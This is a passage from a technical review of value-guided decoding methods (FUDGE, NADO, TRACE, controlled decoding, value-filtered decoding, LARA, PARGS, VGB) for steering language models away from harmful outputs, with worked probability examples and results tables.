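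On the translation task from the FUDGE experiments, NADO reached a BLEU score of 21.04 and a formality of 0.53, compared with 17.96 and 0.51 for FUDGE. Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the base model's own texts. That is plausible, but the two methods also differ in other ways. NADO's network shares the translation model's encoder, which gives it access to the Spanish sentence, while FUDGE's discriminator receives only the English prefix. NADO also has the consistency term, which in an ablation on the keyword task mainly kept text quality from deteriorating over many epochs of training.

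### Summing over futures in a simpler model

FUDGE and NADO both need a network to learn what the base model might write next as well as which texts are acceptable. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) separates these tasks. It trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the base model, as *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang et al., 2023) did for logical constraints, and pairs it with a small classifier for complete texts. With these two models, a program can calculate the expected verdict exactly, without sampling continuations.

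The classifier gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1. It scores a text by multiplying the weights of all the text's tokens, and the score is meant to be the probability that the text is acceptable. An insult might have a weight of 0.01 and most other words a weight close to 1.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the text. With no tokens left to write, the future contributes a factor of 1. With one token left, the program considers each hidden state that could come next and takes the average weight of the tokens that state produces. It then averages these figures over the possible next states. With two tokens left, it does the same but multiplies each state's average weight by the result it has already stored for one token, and so on. If B(k, z) is the expected product of the weights of the next k tokens, starting from hidden state z, then

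B(k, z) = sum over next states z′ of P(z′ | z) × w(z′) × B(k − 1, z′)

where P(z′ | z) is the probability of moving from z to z′, and w(z′) is the average weight of the tokens that z′ produces.

Suppose there are two hidden states, a calm one with an average weight of 0.99 and an angry one with 0.80. The calm state stays calm 90 percent of the time, and the angry state stays angry 70 percent of the time. With one token left, the expected factor is 0.971 from the calm state and 0.857 from the angry one. With two left, the factors are 0.93 and 0.77. The gap is wider when more text remains, so the method steers away from anger before an insult has appeared.

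The actual model has 4,096 hidden states. For a text of 20 tokens, the program stores about 82,000 numbers, while GPT-2 could write roughly 10⁹⁴ different sequences of that length. The stored numbers do not depend on the prefix, so the program can reuse them in every later generation. After each token, it only has to update the probabilities of the hidden states and combine them with the stored numbers.

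### Detoxification results and costs

Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on GPT-2 Large with the set-up Liu and colleagues used for DExperts. The table also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which retrains the base model on pairs of better and worse texts. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model, and diversity is the number of distinct two-token sequences relative to text length.

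| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, sharpened | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |

The sharpened version pushes the estimated probabilities towards 0 and 1 during generation, which strengthens the veto but departs from the exact rule. On Google's newer Gemma-2B model, TRACE reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 23 to 2 percent, while DPO reduced it to 6 percent.

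TRACE's reported lead over older steering methods is less certain. Weng and colleagues took their figure for DExperts, 12.8 percent, from the 2021 experiments. In those experiments, unsteered GPT-2 had a rate of 52 percent, about twice what Weng and colleagues measured for it. The scoring or the set-up must have changed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Weng and colleagues also took FUDGE's figure, 37.1 percent, from an earlier paper, and it is implausibly higher than the rate they measured without any steering. The comparison with unsteered GPT-2 and DPO is more reliable because they ran both themselves.

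TRACE adds about 10 percent to generation time, whereas DExperts makes generation two to three times as slow. Most of TRACE's computing time goes into preparation. Sampling 10 million texts from GPT-2 Large took about 18 hours on one graphics processor, and training the hidden Markov model took two more. After that, fitting the weights for a new attribute takes at most about ten seconds. Results depend somewhat on how well the hidden Markov model imitates the language model. On Gemma-2B, 3 percent of prompts had a toxic continuation when the hidden Markov model was trained on one million samples, compared with 2 percent when it was trained on 10 million.

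### What token weights cannot express

The exact calculation requires the classifier to be a product of separate token weights, so each token must contribute the same factor regardless of its position or context. Toxicity does not fit this assumption exactly, as Weng and colleagues confirm. In predicting toxicity scores, the product classifier had a cross-entropy of 0.386, against 0.007 for a neural classifier (lower is better). TRACE still removed most toxic continuations, probably because toxicity in short texts comes largely from particular words.

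The assumption fails completely when the harm comes from a combination. In the cleaning guide, bleach and the descaler are each acceptable alone. For a text that contains both to score 0.01 or less, at least one of the two words needs a weight of 0.1 or less. The classifier would then reject most guides that mention only that cleaner. If both words have a weight of 0.99, the dangerous guide scores about 0.98.

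During generation, every candidate token follows the same prefix, so in the basic version of TRACE the weights of the prefix tokens cancel when the probabilities are rescaled. "Descaler" therefore gets the same weight at step six whether or not step two recommended bleach. Only the hidden Markov model's state could carry that information forward, and it affects which words are likely to follow, not how dangerous the words are in combination.

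The weights also can't penalize the web service for lacking a check. No weight can be greater than 1, so adding code can never raise a program's score, even when that code is the missing check. And since multiplication ignores order, three pages copied from a novel get the same score as the same words shuffled.

Weng and colleagues suggest looking for more expressive classifiers that still allow an exact sum. One example is the finite automata that Zhang and colleagues combined with hidden Markov models. An automaton can record whether bleach has appeared and whether a rinse has followed, and a program can still add up the probabilities of all continuations under a hidden Markov model. But someone has to know the dangerous combination in advance and describe it as tokens.

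### Which harms have early signs?

A discriminator needs to change a token's probability only where the choice of token affects how likely an acceptable ending is. If all candidates make an acceptable ending equally likely, the exact rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't matter that the outcome is unpredictable. To learn a difference between candidates, the discriminator must be able to detect what the difference depends on, and the training texts must contain enough examples of it.

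In *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) found that even large language models have difficulty judging prefixes without special training. They had models of the time, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, rank pairs of texts by how well they met a requirement to include certain keywords. The models ranked finished sentences accurately. Accuracy dropped sharply for pairs of prefixes that differed only in the last word, although it stayed above 60 percent for many models. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a prefix with the supposedly wrong last word can still lead to a sentence with all the keywords.

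Rough estimates can still be useful. Most of the models ranked texts by toxicity only a little better than chance, but for Falcon-7B-Instruct, reweighting by such estimates reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 21.5 to 12.5 percent.

Copying has the clearest early signs of the three example harms. Each additional word that matches the book makes it more likely that the base model is reciting it, so the value falls steadily as the match grows. A neural discriminator like FUDGE's or NADO's can learn this for books that appear among its labelled examples, but what it learns about one novel helps little with another. TRACE cannot learn it from token weights, and its 4,096 hidden states are too few to track a position in a 100,000-word novel. For known books, a program that searches for matching passages provides better evidence than any of the three methods.

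In the web service, the first two lines look the same whether or not a check will follow. The early sign is a habit of the base model, and a discriminator can learn it only if the model finishes many such programs and the results are tested. NADO's training procedure does this. FUDGE's does too if its training texts come from the base model, but if people wrote the programs, it would learn their habits instead. The defect also has to be common enough to appear in many training samples. If it occurs in one output in 10,000, the 80,000 samples that Meng and colleagues used for translation would contain about eight examples, and the 10 million that Yang and Klein used for couplets would contain about a thousand.

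In the cleaning guide example, a discriminator that reads the prompt can assign a low value from the first word if the user asked for a toxic gas. If the user asked for cleaning tips, perhaps one in fifty guides that recommend bleach goes on to recommend an acidic descaler without rinsing first. The value after "bleach" is then 0.98, so the exact rule barely discourages the word. This is right because most of those guides are harmless. The value drops only when the descaler appears, several steps later. The discriminator must then connect the descaler with the bleach, which a neural network can learn to do from enough examples.

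If there are too few examples of texts that contain both bleach and an acid, the approach Yang and Klein took with couplets might help. One discriminator could estimate the probability that bleach will appear, and another the probability that an acid will. Each is far more common than the combination. But multiplying the estimates assumes that the two events are independent given the prefix, and a guide to cleaning toilets is more likely than most texts to recommend both.

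## How is value-guided decoding used for safety?

FUDGE and NADO steered models towards attributes such as rhyme, topic and formality. Later systems use the same kind of value estimate to keep chat models from giving harmful answers. Some reweight every token by its estimated value, some remove tokens whose value is too low, and others let the base model write several passages and keep the one with the highest value.

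### Controlled decoding, by token or by block

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2023) trains a network called a prefix scorer to estimate the average reward of the finished response if the base model continues from the current prefix. If the reward is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other, this average is the value, which is the probability that the finished response will be acceptable.

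The token-by-token version multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(λ × score) and rescales, where λ is the strength. This shortcut puts the average reward in the exponent instead of averaging the exponentials. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, at each step, it gives the best trade-off between expected reward and divergence from the base model's next-token probabilities, assuming the base model writes everything after that token. This is a narrower goal than the sequence-level one.

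"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" trains the scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE follows Yang and Klein and uses the reward of the finished text as the target for every prefix of that text. CD-Q instead uses the average of the scorer's own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the text. NADO's consistency term encourages the same relation between successive estimates. CD-FUDGE's targets are right on average but depend on how a single text turned out, while CD-Q's vary less but repeat any error in the later estimates. CD-Q can also learn from texts that the base model did not write, as long as the base model's probabilities are available.

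The scorer can also choose between blocks of text. In this blockwise version, the base model writes several continuations of, say, 32 tokens each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. It repeats this until the response is complete. This is a compromise between token-by-token control and best-of-N, which generates N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Unlike best-of-N, the blockwise version can show the user each block as soon as it is chosen.

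Mudgal and colleagues tested these methods on the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google model. When the reward was the length of the response, choosing among 6 blocks gave about the same length and divergence from the base model as choosing among 50 complete responses. Token-by-token control was less effective than either, but better than several methods that retrain the model.

The more relevant test used a reward model trained on people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Mudgal and colleagues had a larger PaLM 2 model compare the steered responses with unsteered ones. Token-by-token control improved little on the retrained models, blockwise control improved on them substantially, and best-of-N on complete responses did better still. Larger blocks did better than smaller ones, up to 32 tokens, the largest size they tried.

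### Why blocks did better than tokens

Noise in the scorer is probably part of the explanation. On pairs of finished responses, the reward model agreed with people's preferences 71 percent of the time, and both prefix scorers agreed about 63 percent of the time. The prefix scorers presumably do worse on prefixes that differ by a single token.

Longer blocks tend to differ more in value. Under the base model, the value of a prefix is the average of the possible values one token later, so successive changes in value are uncorrelated and their variances add. If each token changes the value by a typical amount d, a block of 32 tokens changes it by about √32 × d, or 5.7 times as much. A scorer with equally large errors in both cases therefore ranks blocks much more reliably than single tokens.

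Choosing among blocks also keeps the text closer to what the base model would write, because the base model writes each block without interference. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so overestimating every value by the same factor doesn't change which block is chosen, though it would distort an exponential weight.

This may also explain why the scorer worked with base models it was not trained for. Mudgal and colleagues replaced the smallest PaLM 2 with larger versions and kept the CD-Q scorer, and the blockwise method still performed about as well as best-of-N. The models belong to one family and probably continue texts in similar ways, and moderate errors in the values often don't change their order.

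The test used a single score for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it does not show how many harmful responses the method prevented. Mudgal and colleagues warn that alignment techniques were inconsistent at improving safety.

### Exponential weights and thresholds

Several related methods differ only in how they use the score. Value-augmented sampling uses the same exponential weights as controlled decoding. ARGS adds a multiple of the score to each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. CARDS draws a candidate from the base model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how its score compares with a target. The target rises as the text gets longer.

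In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) object that such methods change responses that would have been safe anyway. Their alternative removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. The example below uses invented numbers, with a strength of 2 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Token | Base model | Value | Exponential weight | Threshold |
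|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.242 | 0.263 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0 |

The threshold removes C and leaves the odds of A over B at 2.8 to 1. The exponential weight leaves C with a probability of 1 percent. Raising the strength to 10 would make C's probability negligible, but it would also raise the odds of A over B to 4.6 to 1, even though A and B are almost equally safe. If no token has a value below the threshold, the filter does nothing, whereas the exponential weight still shifts the probabilities.

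Among all next-token distributions that avoid the tokens below the threshold, the filtered distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. It still differs from the exact rule, under which 1 percent of sequences in the two-step example start with *a*. The value after *a* is 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 removes *a*, while a threshold of 0.005 leaves it at 50 percent, as the existence test does.

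### The safety floor

Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering by the true value never makes a prompt's responses less safe on average. The value of a prefix is the average value over the next tokens. If that average is at least c, removing tokens with values below c cannot lower it. Repeating this argument backwards from the end of the text shows that the filtered model's probability of finishing safely is at least c from every prefix it reaches, a guarantee they call the safety floor.

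If the verdict depends only on the finished text, the true value gives a much stronger guarantee than the floor. The value of a finished text is then 1 or 0, so any threshold above zero blocks the last token of every harmful response. The filter also cannot reach a dead end from a prefix whose value is at least the threshold c. The values of the next tokens average to that of the prefix, so at least one of them must be at least c. With perfect estimates, even a threshold of 0.01 would prevent all harm for any prompt whose value is at least 0.01.

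In practice, then, harm gets through because the estimates are wrong, and the floor says nothing about how wrong they are.

### A limit on unnecessary interventions

The filter interferes unnecessarily when it blocks a token in a response that would have ended safely. This happens when the value dips below the threshold and would have recovered. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe responses affected is at most

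c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

where p is the base model's probability of a safe response to a prompt, and the average runs over the prompts of safe responses. If p is 0.9 for every prompt and the threshold is 0.2, the limit is 0.25 × 0.111, or 2.8 percent.

The proof tracks the odds of a harmful ending as the text grows. In this example, they start at 1 to 9. A value of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, which is 36 times as high. The proof must establish how often the odds of harm can rise 36-fold during a response that ends safely.

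Suppose the next word is "first" in 60 percent of the continuations that end harmfully and in 20 percent of those that end safely. Seeing "first" multiplies the odds of harm by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and seeing any other word multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over texts that end safely, the multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. This average is 1 at every step, whatever the percentages.

Among safe texts, the odds of harm therefore form a nonnegative martingale, like the money of a gambler who plays fair games and cannot go into debt. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with one coin has at most a 1/36 chance (about 2.8 percent) of ever reaching 36 coins, since otherwise the gambler's average money would exceed one coin.

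When prompts differ, the average in the formula reduces to the overall share of harmful responses divided by the share of safe ones, because prompts with a high p contribute more of the safe responses. If 86 percent of responses are safe, the limit is 4 percent at a threshold of 0.2 and 16 percent at a threshold of 0.5.

### Recalibration for a learned value

The gambler's argument holds only for the true value. A learned estimate can drift up or down in ways a fair game would not, so the formula no longer applies. Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit with conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples.

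Developers let the base model answer a set of new prompts, keep the safe responses, and record each one's lowest estimate at any token. The filter would have interfered with a response exactly when this lowest estimate is below the threshold. Developers choose an acceptable rate α of interference with safe responses and take the highest threshold that stays within it. With 860 safe responses and an α of 5 percent, at most 42 of them may have a lowest estimate below the threshold. The rate then stays within α on average for further prompts of the same kind, however poor the estimates are.

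This guarantee is only that the method will leave most safe responses alone. An estimator that produced random numbers would also satisfy it, and would interfere with harmful responses about as rarely as with safe ones. The method has no corresponding recalibration for the safety floor, so it does not guarantee that it will stop harmful responses.

### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which are public datasets for safety training. They trained a small network to estimate the value from the base model's internal activations, using 5,000 prompts per dataset and 16 or 24 responses per prompt.

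At each step, the system draws one token from the base model and accepts it if its estimated value reaches the threshold. If not, the system draws 39 more and takes the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest estimate. This fallback makes the veto soft, because the text can continue with a token that the filter rejected.

The table gives results on HH-RLHF in percent. Without the filter, 84 percent of responses were harmless.

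| Permitted rate α | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the unfiltered response | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 | 1.5 |
| 45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 4.5 |
| 65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 | 9.5 |
| 85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 | 68.0 |

The strictest limit on unnecessary interventions brought no measurable gain in safety. To cut harmful responses from 16 to 6.5 percent, the limit on the share of safe responses altered, α, had to be set at 45 percent. Einbinder and colleagues found that the actual share stayed close to α, so preventing much of the harm meant altering nearly half of the safe responses. The filter was still more selective than the competing methods, which altered every response.

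At the same level of safety, the filter kept responses much closer to the base model's than controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS did. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar to or better than theirs on two datasets and no better on PKU-SafeRLHF. Generation slowed from about 69 tokens per second at the lowest α to 45 at the highest.

All of these figures depend on the judgment of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which labelled the training responses as safe or unsafe and also judged the results. The filter may therefore have learned some of the model's mistakes. The researchers agreed with the model on 256 of 280 examples, after adjusting its instructions to match human labels. Those instructions count any explicit slur as unsafe, even in a text that condemns the slur. For helpfulness, the model had to ignore ethics and mark a response helpful if it did what the user asked, including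 help with a crime, so some of the drop in helpfulness comes from refusing harmful requests.

In one published example, the filter's look-ahead prevented a harmful response by replacing one harmless word with another. Asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, Mistral began by disapproving of crime and then offered to "provide some". The unfiltered model continued with "advice" and went on to discuss planning a theft, while the filtered model wrote "tips" and went on to discuss jewellery appraisal. In another example, filtering made the response worse. The unfiltered model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, but the filtered model departed from the refusal partway through and began to describe the device. Blocking a token in a safe response makes the base model write a new continuation, which can be worse if the estimates are wrong.

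These datasets also make early detection easier. Many of the prompts ask for something harmful, so whether a response is safe depends largely on whether it begins to comply. In the first quarter of a response, the estimator already ranked a safe response above an unsafe one about 95 percent of the time, almost as often as in the last quarter. A defect like the missing check in the web service is much harder to detect early. Even on these datasets, the estimates were poor as probabilities, differing from the actual frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so a threshold of 0.5 did not correspond to a 50 percent chance of a safe ending.

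### Are thresholds more robust to errors?

Einbinder and colleagues argue that a threshold filter tolerates errors in the value estimates better than exponential weighting does, because an error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, while any error changes an exponential weight. If no estimate is off by more than η, errors can shift the exponentially weighted next-token distribution by at most tanh(λη/2) in total variation distance, where λ is the weighting strength. For η = 0.1, this limit is 10 percentage points at λ = 2 and 46 at λ = 10. Errors of that size do not change the filter's distribution if every true value is further than 0.1 from the threshold.

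The comparison reverses near the threshold, where an error in the value estimate can change a token's probability more under a veto than under exponential weighting. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and a true value of 0.55, and token B has probability 0.4 and a true value of 0.9. If the estimate for A is too low by 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 removes A, which lowers its probability from 60 percent to zero. With exponential weights of strength 5, the same error lowers A's probability from 21 to 14 percent.

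An experiment tested this on real responses by adding random noise to the estimates at every step. The noise level is the size of the noise relative to the normal variation of the estimates within a response. The strength of controlled decoding was set so that both methods aimed for a similar average value. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses.

| Dataset | Method | No noise | Level 1 | Level 2 |
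|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Value filter | 93.5 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Controlled decoding | 90.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Value filter | 93.5 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Controlled decoding | 79.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | Value filter | 92.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| BeaverTails | Controlled decoding | 88.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The filter was ahead in 14 of the 15 comparisons, which also included two lower noise levels. Einbinder and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, but the filter was already ahead without noise. At noise level 1, it lost 8.5 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 3.5 on BeaverTails, while controlled decoding lost nothing on either. With margins of error of 2 to 3 points on each figure, the test shows that the filter was more effective at these settings, but not that noise harms it less.

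The noise test is also a weak test of the theory because controlled decoding ran at a strength of only 0.2. At that strength, even the largest possible difference in value changes the odds between two tokens by only 22 percent, and an error of 0.1 can shift the next-token distribution by at most one percentage point. The theory predicts large errors for exponential weights at higher strengths, which the test did not include.

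### A calibrated penalty for harm

A value of 1 or 0 treats safety as the only goal. When a developer also wants helpful responses, the two scores have to be combined, and someone has to decide how much harm outweighs how much help. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, propose a way to calculate this weight instead of guessing it. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, and scores a response y as

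reward(y) − μ × cost(y)

The developer sets a budget for the average cost, and LARA searches for the smallest penalty weight μ that keeps the average within that budget. Under the sequence-level target for this score, raising μ never raises the average cost, so a program can find this weight by repeatedly halving the search range. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, and chose a weight at the cautious end of the range of statistical uncertainty.

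With best-of-20 on Llama-3.2-3B, lower cost budgets needed larger penalty weights. Lower costs mean safer responses, and the costs here are negative. Choosing by helpfulness alone gave an average cost of −3.50. A budget of −4 needed a penalty weight of 0.6, −4.25 needed 1.7, and −4.5 needed 17.4. No weight could reach −5, because reranking can only select from what the base model writes.

LARA calculates μ for a distribution over complete responses. Token-level methods replace the intractable sum in the exact rule for graded scores with an estimate for each prefix, so they produce a different distribution, and its average cost may miss the budget. Chittepu and colleagues therefore call the token-level version a heuristic.

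The comparison used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with prompts from BeaverTails. For Llama, separate reward and cost models rated the responses to 1,024 prompts. Among the methods that leave the base model unchanged, best-of-20 with the calculated weight gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The token-level methods produced responses that were less harmful but also less helpful than the unsteered model's. Safe-RLHF, which retrains the model with a similar constraint, did better than all of these methods.

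CD-Q, from controlled decoding, did best among the token-level methods and was the only one with a proper value estimate. ARGS applied a reward model for finished responses to unfinished ones, which makes it a graded version of a myopic filter. PARGS was trained on prefixes, but under the assumption that the better of two responses is also better at every earlier point.

The advantage of best-of-20 is less clear with another judge. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, retraining still did best, but CD-Q did much better than before, and the ratings of best-of-20 barely changed with the penalty weight. Chittepu and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini rates general quality instead of separating the two, and so misses the trade-off. Another possibility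 is that some of the improvement appears only when cost models of this kind rate the responses. The model that selected the responses was trained on BeaverTails, and the one that rated them comes from the group that published BeaverTails.

The methods also had different resources in this comparison. Best-of-20 writes 20 complete responses, whereas the token-level methods write one and score 50 candidate tokens at each step. Chittepu and colleagues also had to write their own version of CD-Q because no public code existed. Even so, selecting among complete responses beat controlling single tokens under the reward and cost models, as Mudgal and colleagues also found with a different model and reward.

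### A safety budget for each response

A limit on average cost can be met even when rare responses are very harmful. If 99 responses have a cost of −0.2 and one has a cost of 10, the average is about −0.1, which satisfies a budget of zero. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim for a constraint that holds for almost every response, with a probability approaching one.

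One approach treats generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a series of choices that can each bring rewards and costs, where the costs must stay within a limit. The process runs on the language model's internal representation of the text, plus a safety state that tracks the constraint as the text grows. A simple safety state is a running budget. If a response may incur a total cost of 10, a sentence with a cost of 3 is acceptable when 8 remains but not when 2 remains. Without the budget, the system might not distinguish two prefixes that call for different decisions.

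Ji and colleagues prove their guarantee for a solution of this decision process. The guarantee therefore holds only if the costs capture the harm, some continuation stays within the limit, and the system finds such a continuation. Their practical method, InferenceGuard, leaves the base model's weights unchanged, and they report that it balances safety and task performance better than earlier methods of the same kind.

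The budget records only costs that have already arisen, so it cannot provide look-ahead by itself. In the web service, the first two lines incur no cost, so the budget is still full when the third line opens the file without a check. A system that solved the decision process would have steered towards the check before then, but it would have had to predict what each earlier line leads to.

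## What happens when the look-ahead is wrong?

When value estimates are wrong, a sampler that uses them to filter or reweight tokens can choose tokens that lead to an output the guard would reject. The scorer may never have learned to score unfinished text, or its small errors at each token may add up over a long text. Even a scorer that is accurate on ordinary text can fail on the unusual prefixes that steering produces.

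### Reward models trained on finished texts

The steering method ARGS scores every candidate token with a reward model trained only on finished responses. People had compared these responses in pairs, and training pushed the preferred response's score above the other's. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that this training leaves the scores of prefixes undetermined, because the loss depends only on the scores of finished responses. A model could give any prefix any score without changing its loss.

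In the extreme case, the look-ahead model scores every prefix zero and gives a real score only to the finished text, so steering has no effect until the last token. In the two-step example, the base model almost always ends harmfully after the token *a*. The look-ahead model scores *a* and *b* equally, so half of the outputs start with *a*. With exponential weights of strength 5, the sampler then chooses the harmful ending for 40 percent of those outputs. This makes 20 percent of all outputs harmful, compared with 0.66 percent under the exact rule.

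Real networks generalise from finished texts to prefixes, so their scores are rarely this uninformative. In a summarisation test by Rashid and colleagues, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57. But *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a harm classifier that performed well on the complete responses it was trained on and clearly worse on partial ones.

### What training on prefixes changes

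Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, also trains the reward model on prefixes. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length and assume that the preferred response also has the better prefix. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefixes' scores then determines the probability that a response starting with the first is preferred to one starting with the second.

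This is close to a value, but the score, like that of FUDGE's formality discriminator, reflects how the texts in its dataset continue, not how the base model would continue them.

PARGS also doesn't sample from the sequence-level target. For each prefix length i, multiplying the base model's probabilities by the exponentiated scores and rescaling gives a distribution over prefixes of that length. Rashid and colleagues prove that the method's next-token probabilities are proportional to the ratio of the distribution for length i to the one for length i − 1. If both came from a single distribution over complete texts, this ratio would give that distribution's exact next-token probabilities. But cutting the last token from the longer prefixes doesn't generally produce the distribution for the shorter ones. Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch to avoid an intractable sum.

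On summarisation with GPT-2 Large, PARGS raised the average reward from ARGS's 1.57 to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a model retrained with reinforcement learning. On dialogue with Llama 2, the improvement from ARGS's −0.97 to PARGS's −0.88 was within the margin of error. Choosing the best of 10 complete responses gave an average reward of 0.17.

### Small errors over hundreds of tokens

A scorer trained on prefixes can be nearly right on every prefix and still lead the sampler far from the target. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*. The base model chooses each with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it contains no *c*. Suppose the estimated value is exact for every prefix except those ending in *a*, where it is 10 percent too high.

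The sampler never writes *c*, because the estimate for it is zero. But it writes *a* 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. A text of 200 *a*'s should be as likely as a text of 200 *b*'s, but it is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as likely. Such texts are rare, but the error also shifts the distribution as a whole. Its total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.26 for texts of 200 tokens and 0.71 for texts of 2,000.

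Meng et al. and Rohatgi et al. both show that such errors do not build up when the estimates are consistent, but the estimates in this example are inconsistent. The sampler rescales them by dividing by the average estimate of the new candidates, which does not include the earlier 10 percent, so the error remains.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If each estimate is off by about 10 percent in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and after 200 tokens the probability of a text is typically off by a factor of about 4. The noise test of value-filtered decoding used random errors of this kind. A learned scorer may instead give the same phrase too high a score every time it appears, and those errors don't cancel.

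### An estimate that comes one token late

Another example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows how a scorer can lose all its influence. Each token is 0 or 1, the base model generates both equally often, and every 1 multiplies a text's weight in the target by e, or about 2.72. As a result, 73 percent of tokens in the target are 1s. Suppose the estimate lags by one token, so each new prefix gets the correct value of the prefix before it.

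Every estimate is still within a factor of two of the truth, but both candidates always receive the same score, so the sampler writes exactly what the base model would. In 200 tokens, it produces about 100 ones instead of 146. If a checker then rejected texts with fewer than 120 ones, it would reject about 99.7 percent of the sampler's output and almost nothing from the target.

In the web service that reads files for its visitors, a classifier could lag like this by reacting to the missing path check only after the model has written the code that opens the file. Its low estimate would come too late to prevent that choice, but would still show that the choice was bad, and a sampler that can delete tokens could use it to go back and remove the bad code.

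### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, treats generation as a random walk over prefixes. Let V̂ be the estimated value. From a prefix s, the walk can add a token or delete the last one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

add token t: p(t | s) × V̂(s, t)

delete the last token: V̂(s)

The walk has nothing to delete at the start of the text, and deleting is its only possible move once the text is finished. It also stays where it is half the time, which ensures that it settles into stable proportions.

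This corrects wrong estimates because of how the walk chooses its moves. Each prefix is linked to every prefix one token longer, and the link's weight is the base model's probability of the longer prefix times its estimated value. At each step, the walk follows one of the links at its current prefix, forward or back, with probability proportional to the link's weight. In the long run, it visits each prefix or finished text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished text has only one link. If the checker's verdict is used as the value of a finished text, that link's weight is p(y) times the verdict, which is exactly the text's weight in the sequence-level target. Errors in the estimates for unfinished text therefore affect how long the walk takes to settle, but not the proportions of finished texts.

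In the two-step example, suppose the estimate is an uninformative 0.5 after both *a* and *b*, but the checker's verdicts on finished texts are exact. After *a*, the harmful ending has weight 0, the safe ending 0.01 and deletion 0.5, so the walk goes back 98 percent of the time. After *b*, it finishes two thirds of the time. In the long run, 1 percent of the finished texts start with *a*, which is the correct share. Without deletion, the same estimates would make that share 50 percent.

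### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes that the checker's verdict on finished texts is exact and that every estimate for a prefix is within a factor 1 + ε of the true value. For texts of H tokens, the number of steps the walk needs then grows roughly as H² × (1 + ε)⁴. If the walk stops at a finished text, that text comes from almost exactly the target distribution. The chance of that may be only about 1 in H, so the system may have to repeat the walk many times. Rohatgi and colleagues put the total at about H³ steps and note that a known modification reduces it to about H².

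For a text of 500 tokens, H² is 250,000, before constants and logarithms. If one in ten drafts from the base model is acceptable, generating whole drafts until one passes takes about 5,000 tokens. The walk is therefore worth considering mainly when acceptable drafts are extremely rare.

The accuracy condition is also hard for a safety classifier to meet. An estimate of 0.01 for a true value of 0.001 is off by less than one percentage point, but it is ten times too high, which multiplies the theorem's step count by up to 10,000. At a true dead end, the estimate has to be exactly zero. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee if only the absolute error is limited.

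They also prove a weaker result under a weaker assumption, which limits the relative error only on average over prefixes of acceptable texts and does not require an exact checker. The result limits how much rarer most texts in the target can become, but for 200 tokens and average errors of up to a factor of two, it still allows texts making up 90 percent of the target to become up to 384,000 times rarer. It also does not directly limit how often the walk returns an output that the guard would reject.

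### Backtracking in experiments

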